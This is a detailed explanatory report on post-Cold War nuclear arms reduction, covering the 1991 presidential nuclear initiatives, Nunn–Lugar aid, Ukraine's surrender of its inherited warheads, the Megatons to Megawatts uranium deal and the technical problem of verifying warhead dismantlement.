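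During the Cold War, the United States kept tactical nuclear weapons in Europe to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. Russia now gives a similar reason for keeping its own, citing American and NATO conventional superiority, and it has refused to negotiate limits on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The promise to destroy these weapons became harder to keep once Russia wanted them again.

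Better monitoring might not have saved the promise. Inspectors could have established how many warheads Russia kept, but Russian officers were already discussing the change of policy in public. The United States lacked a good response. It could have rebuilt its nuclear artillery, but it had given those weapons up because it saw little use for them. It also had no treaty to invoke. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) uses the word "violation" only for breaches of legal obligations and leaves the initiatives to a "voluntary discussion" in an attached document. American judgements have also been inconsistent. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department found in 2022 that Russia was in compliance with the initiatives, although Russia had not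 given up the Iskander's nuclear role.

### Gorbachev's earlier first moves

Gorbachev had already tried going first in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times even though the United States kept testing, much as Osgood's GRIT strategy recommends, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and it doubted that it could verify a ban. The first reason contributed more to the failure, because reassurance could not win over a government that preferred to keep testing even if the other side stopped.

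In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. NATO did not match this with unilateral cuts. But American tactical nuclear weapons were meant to stop a Soviet invasion, which became less likely as the tanks withdrew. The troop cuts, followed by the collapse of the communist governments in Eastern Europe, made it much easier for Bush to give up his nuclear artillery three years later. In that sense the United States did respond to the 1988 announcement, but late and by cutting nuclear weapons rather than troops. The National Security Archive (2016) goes further and finds that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

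The United States did not match Gorbachev's first test moratorium, but Congress imposed an American moratorium a year after his second, which began in October 1991. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992.

### How well the models fit

Bush's announcement was closer to GRIT than to tit-for-tat, because he described his steps in advance, invited a reply and promised to go ahead even without one. But Osgood had recommended small steps to reduce tension between hostile governments, while Bush gave up whole classes of weapons after relations had improved. Gorbachev's reply looks more like tit-for-tat, since he copied most of the American list and added to it, although tit-for-tat needs many rounds and this exchange had two.

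It also requires each side to see what the other has just done. Satellites could show whether bombers stood ready for take-off, and the START I inspections later covered the strategic missiles. Neither side could see the tactical warheads, because a full storage bunker looks the same as an empty one in satellite images. These warheads were the largest part of the exchange, and each government had to rely on the other's statements and its own spies to track them.

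The risk of moving first is disputed. *Following START*, an article in the journal Foreign Policy Analysis, argues that the United States took significant risks. The political risk was real, because Bush would have looked naive if Gorbachev had given him nothing. The military risk was small. Without a Soviet reply, the United States would still have had its tactical bombs and more than 10,000 strategic weapons, and it would have lost artillery shells that could no longer reach Soviet troops. By Kydd's reasoning, such a low-risk concession should do very little to reassure a rival. It may have worked because Gorbachev did not need much reassurance and had his own reasons to pull the weapons back.

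Sceptics conclude that both countries would have made the same cuts without the speeches. The United States had already retired its nuclear demolition charges and several types of short-range and anti-submarine rocket. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up were becoming obsolete and would have been retired anyway. He may well be right about the eventual total, but a weapon that Russia would have scrapped in 1998 could still have been lost or stolen in 1992, and the speeches were meant to deal with that danger. Bush also overrode opponents in Washington. His package went further than Powell or Scowcroft had proposed, and a month before the speech Cheney's department was still defending nuclear artillery.

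### Fast but reversible

The National Security Archive calls the combined effect "real disarmament at lightning speed". START I, by comparison, did not take effect until December 1994, more than two years after the United States had removed tactical weapons from its fleet. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) recommends the method when formal negotiations face strong resistance, because a president can order such cuts without the legislature's approval. That approval can be hard to get; the Senate never approved SALT II, for example.

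A later president can undo the cuts as easily as they were made, without having to tell the other side, but some of the changes are slow to reverse. By 2001 the United States had destroyed thousands of warheads, and the number of navy units certified to handle nuclear weapons had fallen from 200 to 38. Warheads that were only put in storage can be redeployed faster. Russia keeps many of its stored warheads near the units that would fire them, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that it could move them to those units at short notice. Russia removed the last Soviet tactical nuclear weapons from Belarus in 1992, but the president of Belarus said in 2024 that Russia had deployed several dozen nuclear weapons there.

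A 2011 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that these weaknesses might not matter much, because governments make unilateral cuts only when relations are fairly good. Relations have since broken down, but so far the result has been milder than the critics might have expected. The Pentagon predicted around 2021 that Russia's tactical arsenal would grow significantly, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) find that it has not. But the American attitude is changing. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reported that in February 2026 a senior State Department official called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". By August the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give such weapons a larger role in American strategy, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

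## Paying for dismantlement: Nunn–Lugar, the three republics and the uranium purchase

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left more than 11,000 deployed strategic warheads in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. None of the four could easily afford to guard or dismantle them. Over the next two decades the United States paid for much of the work, bought 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from Russia, and helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons on their soil.

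### The 1991 act and what it paid for

START I and the presidential initiatives committed Moscow to withdraw or destroy huge numbers of weapons. But the warheads were spread over hundreds of bases and depots, the economy was collapsing, and newspapers soon reported that Russian nuclear material was turning up on the black market in Western Europe. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2013) recounts that after the failed coup of August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed using American defence money to deal with the danger. Nunn warned that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction or the greatest spread of nuclear weapons in history.

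The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act became law on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. It let the president spend up to $400 million from the Pentagon's budget to help the Soviet Union or its successors transport, store and destroy weapons. The president first had to certify that a recipient was committed to investing substantial resources of its own in the work, forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not reusing material from the destroyed warheads in new ones. The effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn–Lugar, and the Energy Department later ran related programmes of its own. The sums below are from Nikitin and Woolf.

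| Purpose | US fiscal years | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, launchers and bombers in Russia | 1993–2013 | $1,769 million |
| The same in Ukraine | 1993–2012 | $591 million |
| The same in Kazakhstan | 1994–1996 | $65 million |
| The same in Belarus | 1994–1996 | $3 million |
| Security at warhead storage sites | 1995–2011 | about $840 million |
| Safer transport of warheads | 1992–2011 | $409 million |
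| Security of nuclear materials (Energy Department) | 1993–2012 | nearly $5,500 million |

The United States therefore spent almost three times as much on guarding warheads and nuclear materials as on destroying missiles and bombers, although some of the Energy Department's money went to countries outside the former Soviet Union.

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) kept a running count of what the programme had eliminated. The figures below come from its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

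| | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,473 | 926 |
| ICBM silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 728 | 492 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 |

The scorecard also lists 7,616 of 13,300 warheads as "deactivated", meaning they were no longer deployed. The figure therefore does not show how many warheads Russia took apart.

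### Access, and the end of the programme in Russia

American officials wanted to check that Russia was using the equipment properly, but Russian officers did not want them inside nuclear storage sites. For years Russia would not say exactly how many sites needed better fences and alarms, or let Americans visit them to design the improvements. In February 2003 it agreed to limited access. After Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin decided in 2005 to speed up the work, Russia identified the remaining sites. By the end of 2008 the Americans had finished upgrading the 15 sites assigned to them. The transparency–security trade-off had delayed the work even though both governments wanted the warheads to be safe.

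The agreement that gave the programme its legal basis in Russia expired in June 2013. The United States had offered to extend it on much the same terms, but Russia refused. Nikitin and Woolf report that Russia could by then pay for many of the projects itself. Its officials also complained that Americans had extensive access to Russian military sites while Russians had no similar access in the United States. Some American analysts thought this complaint was fair. But the Pentagon could not give up much of its access, because its contracting rules require it to check how recipients use its equipment.

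Coe and Vaynman's model fits this outcome reasonably well. The inspections exposed as much in 2013 as they had in 1993, but Russia needed the money less, so it had less reason to accept them. The two governments signed a narrower agreement that still covered nuclear materials, research reactors and the scrapping of nuclear submarines. The Russian defence ministry took no part in it, and the United States stopped helping Russia destroy strategic missiles and guard warheads.

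### Three countries with inherited weapons

Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, writes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) that the Soviet nuclear arsenal left in Ukraine was larger than those of Britain, France and China combined.

| | ICBMs | Heavy bombers | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 | 44 | about 1,900 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | about 40 | up to 1,040 on missiles, plus bomber weapons |
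| Belarus | 81 | none | 81 |

Some officials in Washington wanted Ukraine to keep its nuclear weapons as protection against a resurgent Russia. Secretary of State Baker disagreed because he saw no benefit in nuclear rivalries between Moscow and its neighbours, and nobody in the government challenged him.

On 23 May 1992, the United States and the four successor states signed the Lisbon Protocol to START I, in which the four took on the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In a separate letter, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years. The Russian parliament then made START I conditional on all three joining the NPT, which gave Ukraine the power to hold up the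 treaty.

Belarus and Kazakhstan settled with Moscow fairly quickly. Belarus returned its mobile missiles to Russia. Kazakhstan's missiles were all SS-18s, and START I already required the former Soviet side to eliminate 154 SS-18 silos. Destroying the 104 silos in Kazakhstan met two-thirds of that requirement.

Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, largely because of the 1986 disaster at the Chornobyl nuclear power plant. But in return for giving up the weapons it had inherited, its government asked for assurances about its borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling, and a say in how and where the work was done. It also wanted evidence that Russia would not keep the warheads. In March 1992 Kravchuk stopped shipping tactical weapons to Russia because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling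 them. The shipments resumed within about a month, after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling.

### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

Ukraine had custody of the weapons but not full control over them. According to Moscow and Kyiv, launching the ICBMs required orders from both the Russian missile forces' headquarters and the Ukrainian president. Russian officials regularly warned that Ukraine was trying to gain the ability to launch them alone. American officials thought Ukraine might be technically capable of this but considered the warnings overstated.

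In the autumn of 1993 they learned that all the guards at the bunkers holding spare missile warheads and the warheads for bombers' cruise missiles were Ukrainian. They had believed the guards were Russian, so Ukraine had more physical control than they had assumed. Russian commanders were not especially worried, partly because they had served with the Ukrainian officers in the Soviet missile forces, but they had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

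Ukraine would have found it harder to maintain an arsenal than to seize one. Shortly after independence, officers of the rocket army that ran the missiles briefed Ukrainian officials on what maintenance would involve. The warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years. Ukraine would need its own launch control system, a supply of tritium and a way to dispose of old warheads, and it had no test site or Soviet test data to show that the weapons still worked. It had built the SS-24 missiles itself, but its 130 SS-19s depended on Russian factories. Maintaining the arsenal would have cost at least billions of dollars. The government kept this review quiet, perhaps because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

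Ukraine therefore probably could not have used the weapons on its own in 1992. Its engineers might have gained that ability with several years and enough money, but no public evidence shows how long they would have needed.

### Warheads for reactor fuel

Ukraine and Russia first tried to reach a deal by themselves. Kravchuk and Yeltsin announced one at Massandra in Crimea in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. Ukrainian politicians said Kravchuk had given away too much, and Russia accused Ukraine of changing the text. Officials still dispute when one of Kravchuk's advisers deleted the word "all" from the promise to transfer all nuclear weapons. In November the Ukrainian parliament ratified START I with so many conditions that, on one reading, Ukraine would have had to give up only 42 percent of the warheads.

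The United States then joined the talks. On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling, with Ukrainian observers present. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations to make up for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would provide at least $175 million in Nunn–Lugar aid.

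The first instalment was 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in fuel rods for at least 200 warheads, with both sides delivering within ten months. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to make the fuel in advance, so the statement's annex said the United States would advance $60 million against future uranium sales. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) gives the total as $160 million, which may include later payments. Timbie, a State Department adviser who worked on the negotiations, says Washington had refused to proceed with the larger uranium contract with Russia until the Ukrainian question was settled. Officials signed that contract on the same day as the statement.

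The presidents put two commitments in private letters because they were too awkward to publish. Kravchuk promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, well before the public deadline. Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads Ukraine had already returned. Moscow feared this promise would lead other former republics to ask for the same. The two governments later agreed that Russia would write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt.

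Warheads and fuel then moved on agreed monthly schedules. Each side complained of delays. But either could stop its shipments if the other did, so neither risked more than a small part of the total at a time. The last two trains left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, and crews destroyed the last missile silo there in October 2001.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994 at a summit in Budapest. At the same ceremony, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they made these promises to Ukraine:

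- to respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows;
- not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it;
- to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
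- to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, breaking the first two promises. The United States and Britain had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but not to defend them. The clause on the Security Council covered only aggression with nuclear weapons, and Russia could in any case veto any action by the Council.

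The United States deliberately kept the assurances weak. Baker had agreed to offer them only if they repeated commitments the United States had already made elsewhere, and neither he nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. American officials always spoke of "assurances", because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States gave to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so before the signing of the Trilateral Statement the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance", and the other two delegations confirmed this. Ukraine, which had asked for a treaty and been refused, later published the memorandum in a collection of its international treaties.

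Ukraine had leverage to enforce the fuel exchange but not the assurances. It could hold back warheads if the fuel did not arrive, but it had none left when Russia broke its promise twenty years later. The memorandum set no other penalty for breaking it, so its value depended on what the signatories chose to do at the time.

Pifer, writing before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, judged that the weapons would have given Ukraine little or no benefit, partly because few people expected a major war with Russia. The annexation and the full-scale invasion in 2022 have undermined that reason. A working Ukrainian deterrent might have prevented the invasion, but Ukraine did not have one to give up, and building one would have meant years of heavy spending during an economic collapse, without Western aid and next to a Russia determined to stop it. Pifer's other reasons for the decision, the cost and the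 risk of isolation, are still valid. The war gives later governments more reason to doubt written assurances than to think that Ukraine could have kept its arsenal.

### How Russia turned warhead uranium into fuel

In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the United States buy the uranium from Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement on 18 February 1993. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium over 20 years, and the United States would buy the diluted uranium. The programme became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

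Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons uranium contains about 90 percent and reactor fuel 4 to 5 percent. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, in *Looking Back*, explain that Russian plants turned the weapons uranium into a gas and mixed it with slightly enriched uranium containing 1.5 percent. To reach 4.4 percent, the amount of this second material needed for each kilogram of weapons uranium is:

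(90 − 4.4) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 29.5 kilograms

One kilogram of weapons uranium therefore makes about 30.5 kilograms of fuel material, and 500 tonnes make about 15,250 tonnes. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former Russian officials, give the actual total as 15,200 tonnes. About a third of the uranium-235 in the fuel came from the material blended with the weapons uranium.

Russia diluted its weapons uranium with uranium enriched to 1.5 percent, which its engineers made from the depleted uranium left over at their enrichment plants. Natural uranium might have left the fuel with too much uranium-234, an isotope that makes it perform worse in a reactor. Making the 1.5 percent material also gave the plants work. Russia insisted on doing all the dilution on its own territory because the exact isotopic composition of its weapons uranium was secret.

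The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013). For almost 20 years the purchase had supplied about half the fuel used in American nuclear power stations, and so about a tenth of the country's electricity. Russia declined to extend the agreement, saying it needed its remaining surplus for its own nuclear industry.

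### The money and a trade dispute

The contract priced the uranium as reactor fuel rather than by the warhead. Utilities usually buy reactor fuel in two parts, the natural uranium and the work of enriching it, which the industry measures in separative work units. The starting price was $82.10 per unit. At the programme's full rate of 30 tonnes a year, Russia supplied 5.5 million units annually, worth about $450 million at that price. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that the whole deal may have brought in as much as $17 billion, of which about $13 billion went to the Russian treasury. In 1999 the deal provided almost 3 percent of the Russian federal government's revenue.

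A dispute over the natural uranium nearly ended the deal. It made up about a third of the fuel's value, but American mining companies had already brought a trade case against cheap Soviet uranium, and the Commerce Department had imposed a deposit of 116 percent on imports. A 1992 settlement exempted the enrichment work in fuel made from weapons uranium, but not the natural uranium. So from 1995 Russia delivered the fuel but was promptly paid for only about two-thirds of its value. Timbie notes that the American uranium industry employed fewer than 1,200 people. The miners fought harder than anyone on the other side because they stood to lose their jobs, while the benefit of having less weapons uranium was spread over everyone.

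In 1996 Congress allowed Russia to sell the natural uranium in the United States under a quota starting at about 4 percent of the market. Russia considered the quota too small, and deliveries later stopped for more than six months. In March 1999 the governments agreed that Russia could take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium, and a group of Western companies obtained an option to buy it. Deliveries resumed in August.

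The deal also had opponents in Russia. At a parliamentary hearing in 1999, nationalists called for Russia to withdraw, and critics in the press said the price was a tenth of what it should have been. Rybachenkov, representing the foreign ministry, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, by Western estimates, and that its nuclear industry badly needed the money. The parliament rejected the proposal to withdraw.

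### What the monitors could see

American monitors measured the flow and enrichment of uranium in three pipes at the dilution plants. One pipe brought in the weapons uranium, another brought in the 1.5 percent material, and the third carried out the mixture. If the readings matched what dilution should produce, the Americans knew that weapons-grade uranium had gone in and fuel had come out. They later installed equipment that took these measurements remotely. By the time deliveries were 95 percent complete, monitors had also made 359 visits to Russian plants, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. Russia monitored American plants to check that the fuel was used only for peaceful purposes.

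Monitoring the pipes could not show whether the uranium came from dismantled warheads or from stocks that had never been in one. The popular claim that the programme eliminated 20,000 warheads therefore comes from dividing the total uranium by 25 kilograms per warhead, not from counting destroyed weapons. (Measuring the warheads themselves was a separate, harder problem.) The agreement also did not require Russia to declare how much weapons uranium it had left, and that figure is still secret.

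### The plutonium agreement

A similar effort to get rid of plutonium failed. In 2000 the two governments each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium, but the agreement did not take effect until 2011. Putin suspended it in October 2016. He cited hostile American behaviour and said that the United States had not kept its side of the deal (Tabirian 2016, *Putin Signs PMDA Suspension Legislation*). The United States had planned to turn its plutonium into reactor fuel, but the factory for this ran far over budget and the US government wanted to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that buried plutonium could be recovered.

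Russia formally withdrew from the agreement on 27 October 2025. Putin's 2016 decree had also said that Russia would not use the plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) finds that this pledge appears to remain in force unless Putin or a successor revokes it, though its legal status is unclear.

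Plutonium was harder to dispose of than uranium, for both chemical and economic reasons. Uranium-235 and ordinary uranium-238 are the same element, so reversing the dilution takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium mixed with another element can be separated chemically, which left the two sides arguing over what counted as disposal. Utilities also wanted to buy diluted uranium. Plutonium fuel costs more to make than ordinary fuel, so both governments would have had to keep paying for a programme that earned them nothing.

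### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

American aid for scrapping old Russian missiles freed money for new ones only to the extent that Russia would have paid for the work anyway. If a job cost $100 million and Russia would have spent $30 million on it without help, the aid freed $30 million. One objection to these programmes, that every dollar of aid freed a dollar for new missiles, would put the figure at $100 million.

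In the early 1990s that share was probably small, because Russia could not afford the work. Aid for destroying missiles in Russia also averaged only about $84 million a year, much of it provided as equipment and expertise. The objection is stronger for missiles that START I required Russia to destroy, since without American money Russia would have had to pay for the work itself or break the treaty. It also became stronger over time. By 2012 Russia was ready to take over many of the projects, so American money was probably replacing Russian money. The act's condition on military modernisation did little to prevent this, since it required only a presidential certification and left "legitimate" defence needs undefined.

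The objection applies more strongly to the uranium purchase, because it brought in several times as much money, mostly in cash. Pavlov and Rybachenkov say that part of the revenue went to reactor safety, converting defence plants to civilian work and cleaning up contaminated land, but a government that receives money for one purpose can move its other money elsewhere. In exchange, Russia permanently gave up 500 tonnes of uranium, enough for thousands of warheads. It could still build new warheads from the roughly 700 tonnes it had left, but nobody could steal or sell the 500 tonnes as weapons material once it had become reactor fuel.

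## Attempts to verify the warheads themselves

Inspectors have never verified the destruction of a nuclear warhead under a treaty. INF and START I inspectors watched crews cut up missiles, silos and bombers, and American monitors measured weapons uranium as Russia diluted it. None of them could follow a warhead from its missile to a dismantling plant and confirm that technicians had taken it apart. Scientists have worked on the problem since the 1960s and have built machines that can identify weapons plutonium inside a closed container without revealing the measurements. They still have no agreed way to prove that the object in the container is a real warhead, or that a country has no others hidden.

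### Why warheads are harder to inspect

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* explains that past treaties could count deployed warheads through the silos, submarines and bombers that carried them. A warhead in storage has no launcher, and it is small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Its design is also secret, and an inspector who measures its shape, mass and materials closely enough to be sure it is genuine learns a good deal about how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the weapons, so they could not legally show these details to inspectors from most countries.

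The United States measured this conflict in a 1967 exercise called Field Test 34. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) uses the declassified report to describe it. Teams of American officers stood in for Soviet inspectors at four weapons plants and examined 72 objects, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. The teams had different levels of access, each adding to the one before.

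| Access to the weapons | Classified items exposed in the whole test | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| See, weigh and measure the outside | 34 | 48% |
| Look through access doors, use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% |
| Take photographs, use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 60 | 75% |
| Study X-ray images | 112 | 80% |

The teams with the least access did no better than guessing, since an inspector who called every object real would have been right 56 percent of the time. Those with the most access were still wrong one time in five. The plants had not tried to hide secrets. According to the test report, a specially built plant could protect most of them, but only with restrictions that would leave inspectors with very little confidence in the result.

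The plants also tried to deceive inspectors about the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons, for example by altering the readings of laboratory instruments. Inspectors caught 7 of 187 attempts, mostly because equipment failed or staff made mistakes. The report concluded that inspectors needed full control of the measuring equipment. A host worried about spying has good reason to refuse, and the same dispute arose in most later projects.

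### The Black Sea experiment

During the START I talks, the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The United States, which was ahead in these weapons, replied that nobody could verify such a limit. The US Navy also refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships or to say which ones carried nuclear weapons. To challenge the American position, the Soviet government invited scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to measure a real warhead on the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta on 5 July 1989.

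The scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on the missile's launch tube, directly above the warhead. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that ten minutes of data clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The data also showed traces of uranium-232, which meant some of the uranium had previously been in a reactor. A Soviet helicopter carrying large neutron detectors detected the warhead from up to 76 metres away.

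Other instruments did worse. A detector on a ship alongside could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel. Cochran (2011), who led the American team, adds in *The Black Sea Experiment* that shielding a warhead or storing it near a reactor could make it almost impossible to detect. Even the best of these instruments could therefore check for warheads at a known location but could not search a whole country for them.

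Fetter and colleagues concluded that the measurement had revealed no sensitive design information, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had later compared the data with a library of American designs and worked out the general type of the warhead. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, but the scientists had data from only one detector position, and could have learned more from several. Cochran also admits that his team collected about 24 minutes of data, although a KGB officer was standing over them to enforce a ten-minute limit. They did this by adding periods for setting up and calibrating the detector.

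The experiment did not change the American position. START I left out the cruise missiles, and the two governments instead announced a ceiling of 880 deployed missiles, with annual declarations but no inspections.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

Bukharin writes in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material* that by the late 1990s it was apparent the United States and Russia would not exchange classified technical information. Engineers therefore worked on information barriers, which hide the measurements from the inspector. The host places a closed container in front of a detector. A computer inside a sealed cabinet compares the reading with an agreed standard, turns on a green or red light, and deletes the data.

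The standard can be a list of attributes or a template. Attributes are unclassified properties that both sides agree a warhead should have, such as plutonium above a threshold mass. A template is a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, and later warheads have to match it.

A host can cheat on an attribute test because it knows the thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 500 grams of plutonium and a warhead contains 4 kilograms (an invented figure). The host could remove 3.5 kilograms for use in another weapon and still pass. It could also present plutonium that had never been in a warhead. Raising the threshold would make cheating harder but would also reveal more about how much plutonium the weapon contains.

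A template is much better at detecting missing material, and Glaser and colleagues favour it for deep cuts. But if the host supplies a fake warhead to make the template, every identical fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the template warhead from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. They would then have to watch it all the way to the measuring room.

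Both methods also depend on a cabinet that neither side fully trusts. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that an inspector could rig it to leak secret data, and the warhead's owner could rig it to accept harmless objects as warheads. Whichever side checks the cabinet for tampering also gets a chance to tamper with it. If the inspectors supplied the cabinet, the owner would examine it by undisclosed methods and might refuse to return it or to explain what was wrong, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021). If the owner did return it, the inspectors would have to make sure nobody had altered it.

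### The Trilateral Initiative and the Los Alamos demonstration

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, started the Trilateral Initiative. They began designing a system in which IAEA inspectors would permanently monitor weapons material that the two countries no longer needed, so that neither could put it back into weapons. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered verifying complete warheads but chose an easier goal. Inspectors would accept plutonium in classified weapon shapes without trying to establish that it came from a warhead.

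The participants designed an information barrier that answered three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Is its mass above the threshold set for that site?

A gamma-ray detector was used to answer the first two questions. The machine calculated the plutonium's mass by combining gamma-ray readings with a count of the neutrons the plutonium emitted. If anyone opened the machine while it was measuring a secret object, it shut down.

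American scientists demonstrated a similar machine to Russian officials at the Los Alamos laboratory on 16 August 2000, using a pit, the plutonium core of a real warhead. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the machine open, so the visitors could see that it worked. Then they closed it, measured the pit, and remeasured whichever of the two samples the Russians chose. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the machine confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

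This machine also checked the plutonium's age, its symmetry, and the absence of plutonium oxide. These checks made cheating harder, because a host would need old plutonium metal in a symmetrical shape, not just any container of plutonium. But the Americans had built the machine and were operating it, so the visitors could not rule out a hidden switch for faking results by watching the machine produce correct ones.

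The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. Its working group reported that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from monitoring the material. That finding did not cover complete warheads, and the group had developed its method only for plutonium, not uranium. Shea blames politics for the initiative's end. President George W. Bush's administration rejected a wider disarmament agenda that included the project, and Putin's government was less supportive than Yeltsin's had been. Mayhew adds that the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, or when monitoring of the material could stop. Cost was probably not decisive, since one unofficial estimate put it at only $10 million a year. Russian and American scientists kept working on the machine and tested a prototype as late as 2010, but neither government has used it to verify a reduction.

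### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research on dismantlement between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. To avoid passing on secrets, they swapped roles for their first exercises, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British experts playing the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium.

In June 2009 the inspectors followed it through a simulated dismantling plant. They were not allowed to watch the most sensitive work, so they guarded the room from outside:

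1. They swept the empty room with radiation detectors to make sure that it contained no nuclear material.
2. The host brought in the bomb in a sealed container, and the inspectors took control of the entrances.
3. While the hosts took the bomb apart, the inspectors checked all the people and equipment going in or out.
4. They used an information barrier to confirm that the container said to hold the bomb's core gave the expected reading, and ordinary detectors to confirm that the other containers were not radioactive.
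5. They swept the room again to make sure that nothing had stayed behind.

The inspectors reported high confidence that they had tracked the same object from start to finish. They could not confirm that it was a real bomb, because the barrier detected only cobalt. Nobody tried to cheat, so the exercise was a better test of whether the procedures were practical than of whether they would catch a host determined to cheat. The Norwegian hosts found the visit hard to control. They ran short of escorts, sometimes left inspectors alone, and mistakenly let them take measurements that the plan had reserved for the hosts.

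Britain hosted the next exercise at its nuclear weapons laboratory in December 2010, and Norwegians played the inspectors. This time the hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering information. They withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site, unable to work out where someone might divert material or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, recommends that the two sides settle detailed procedures well before any visit, so that inspections depend less on the host's goodwill.

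The two countries also improved their information barrier so that it could detect whether plutonium was weapons-grade. They tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, then made it more accurate and tested it on standard samples in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but they were still studying how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

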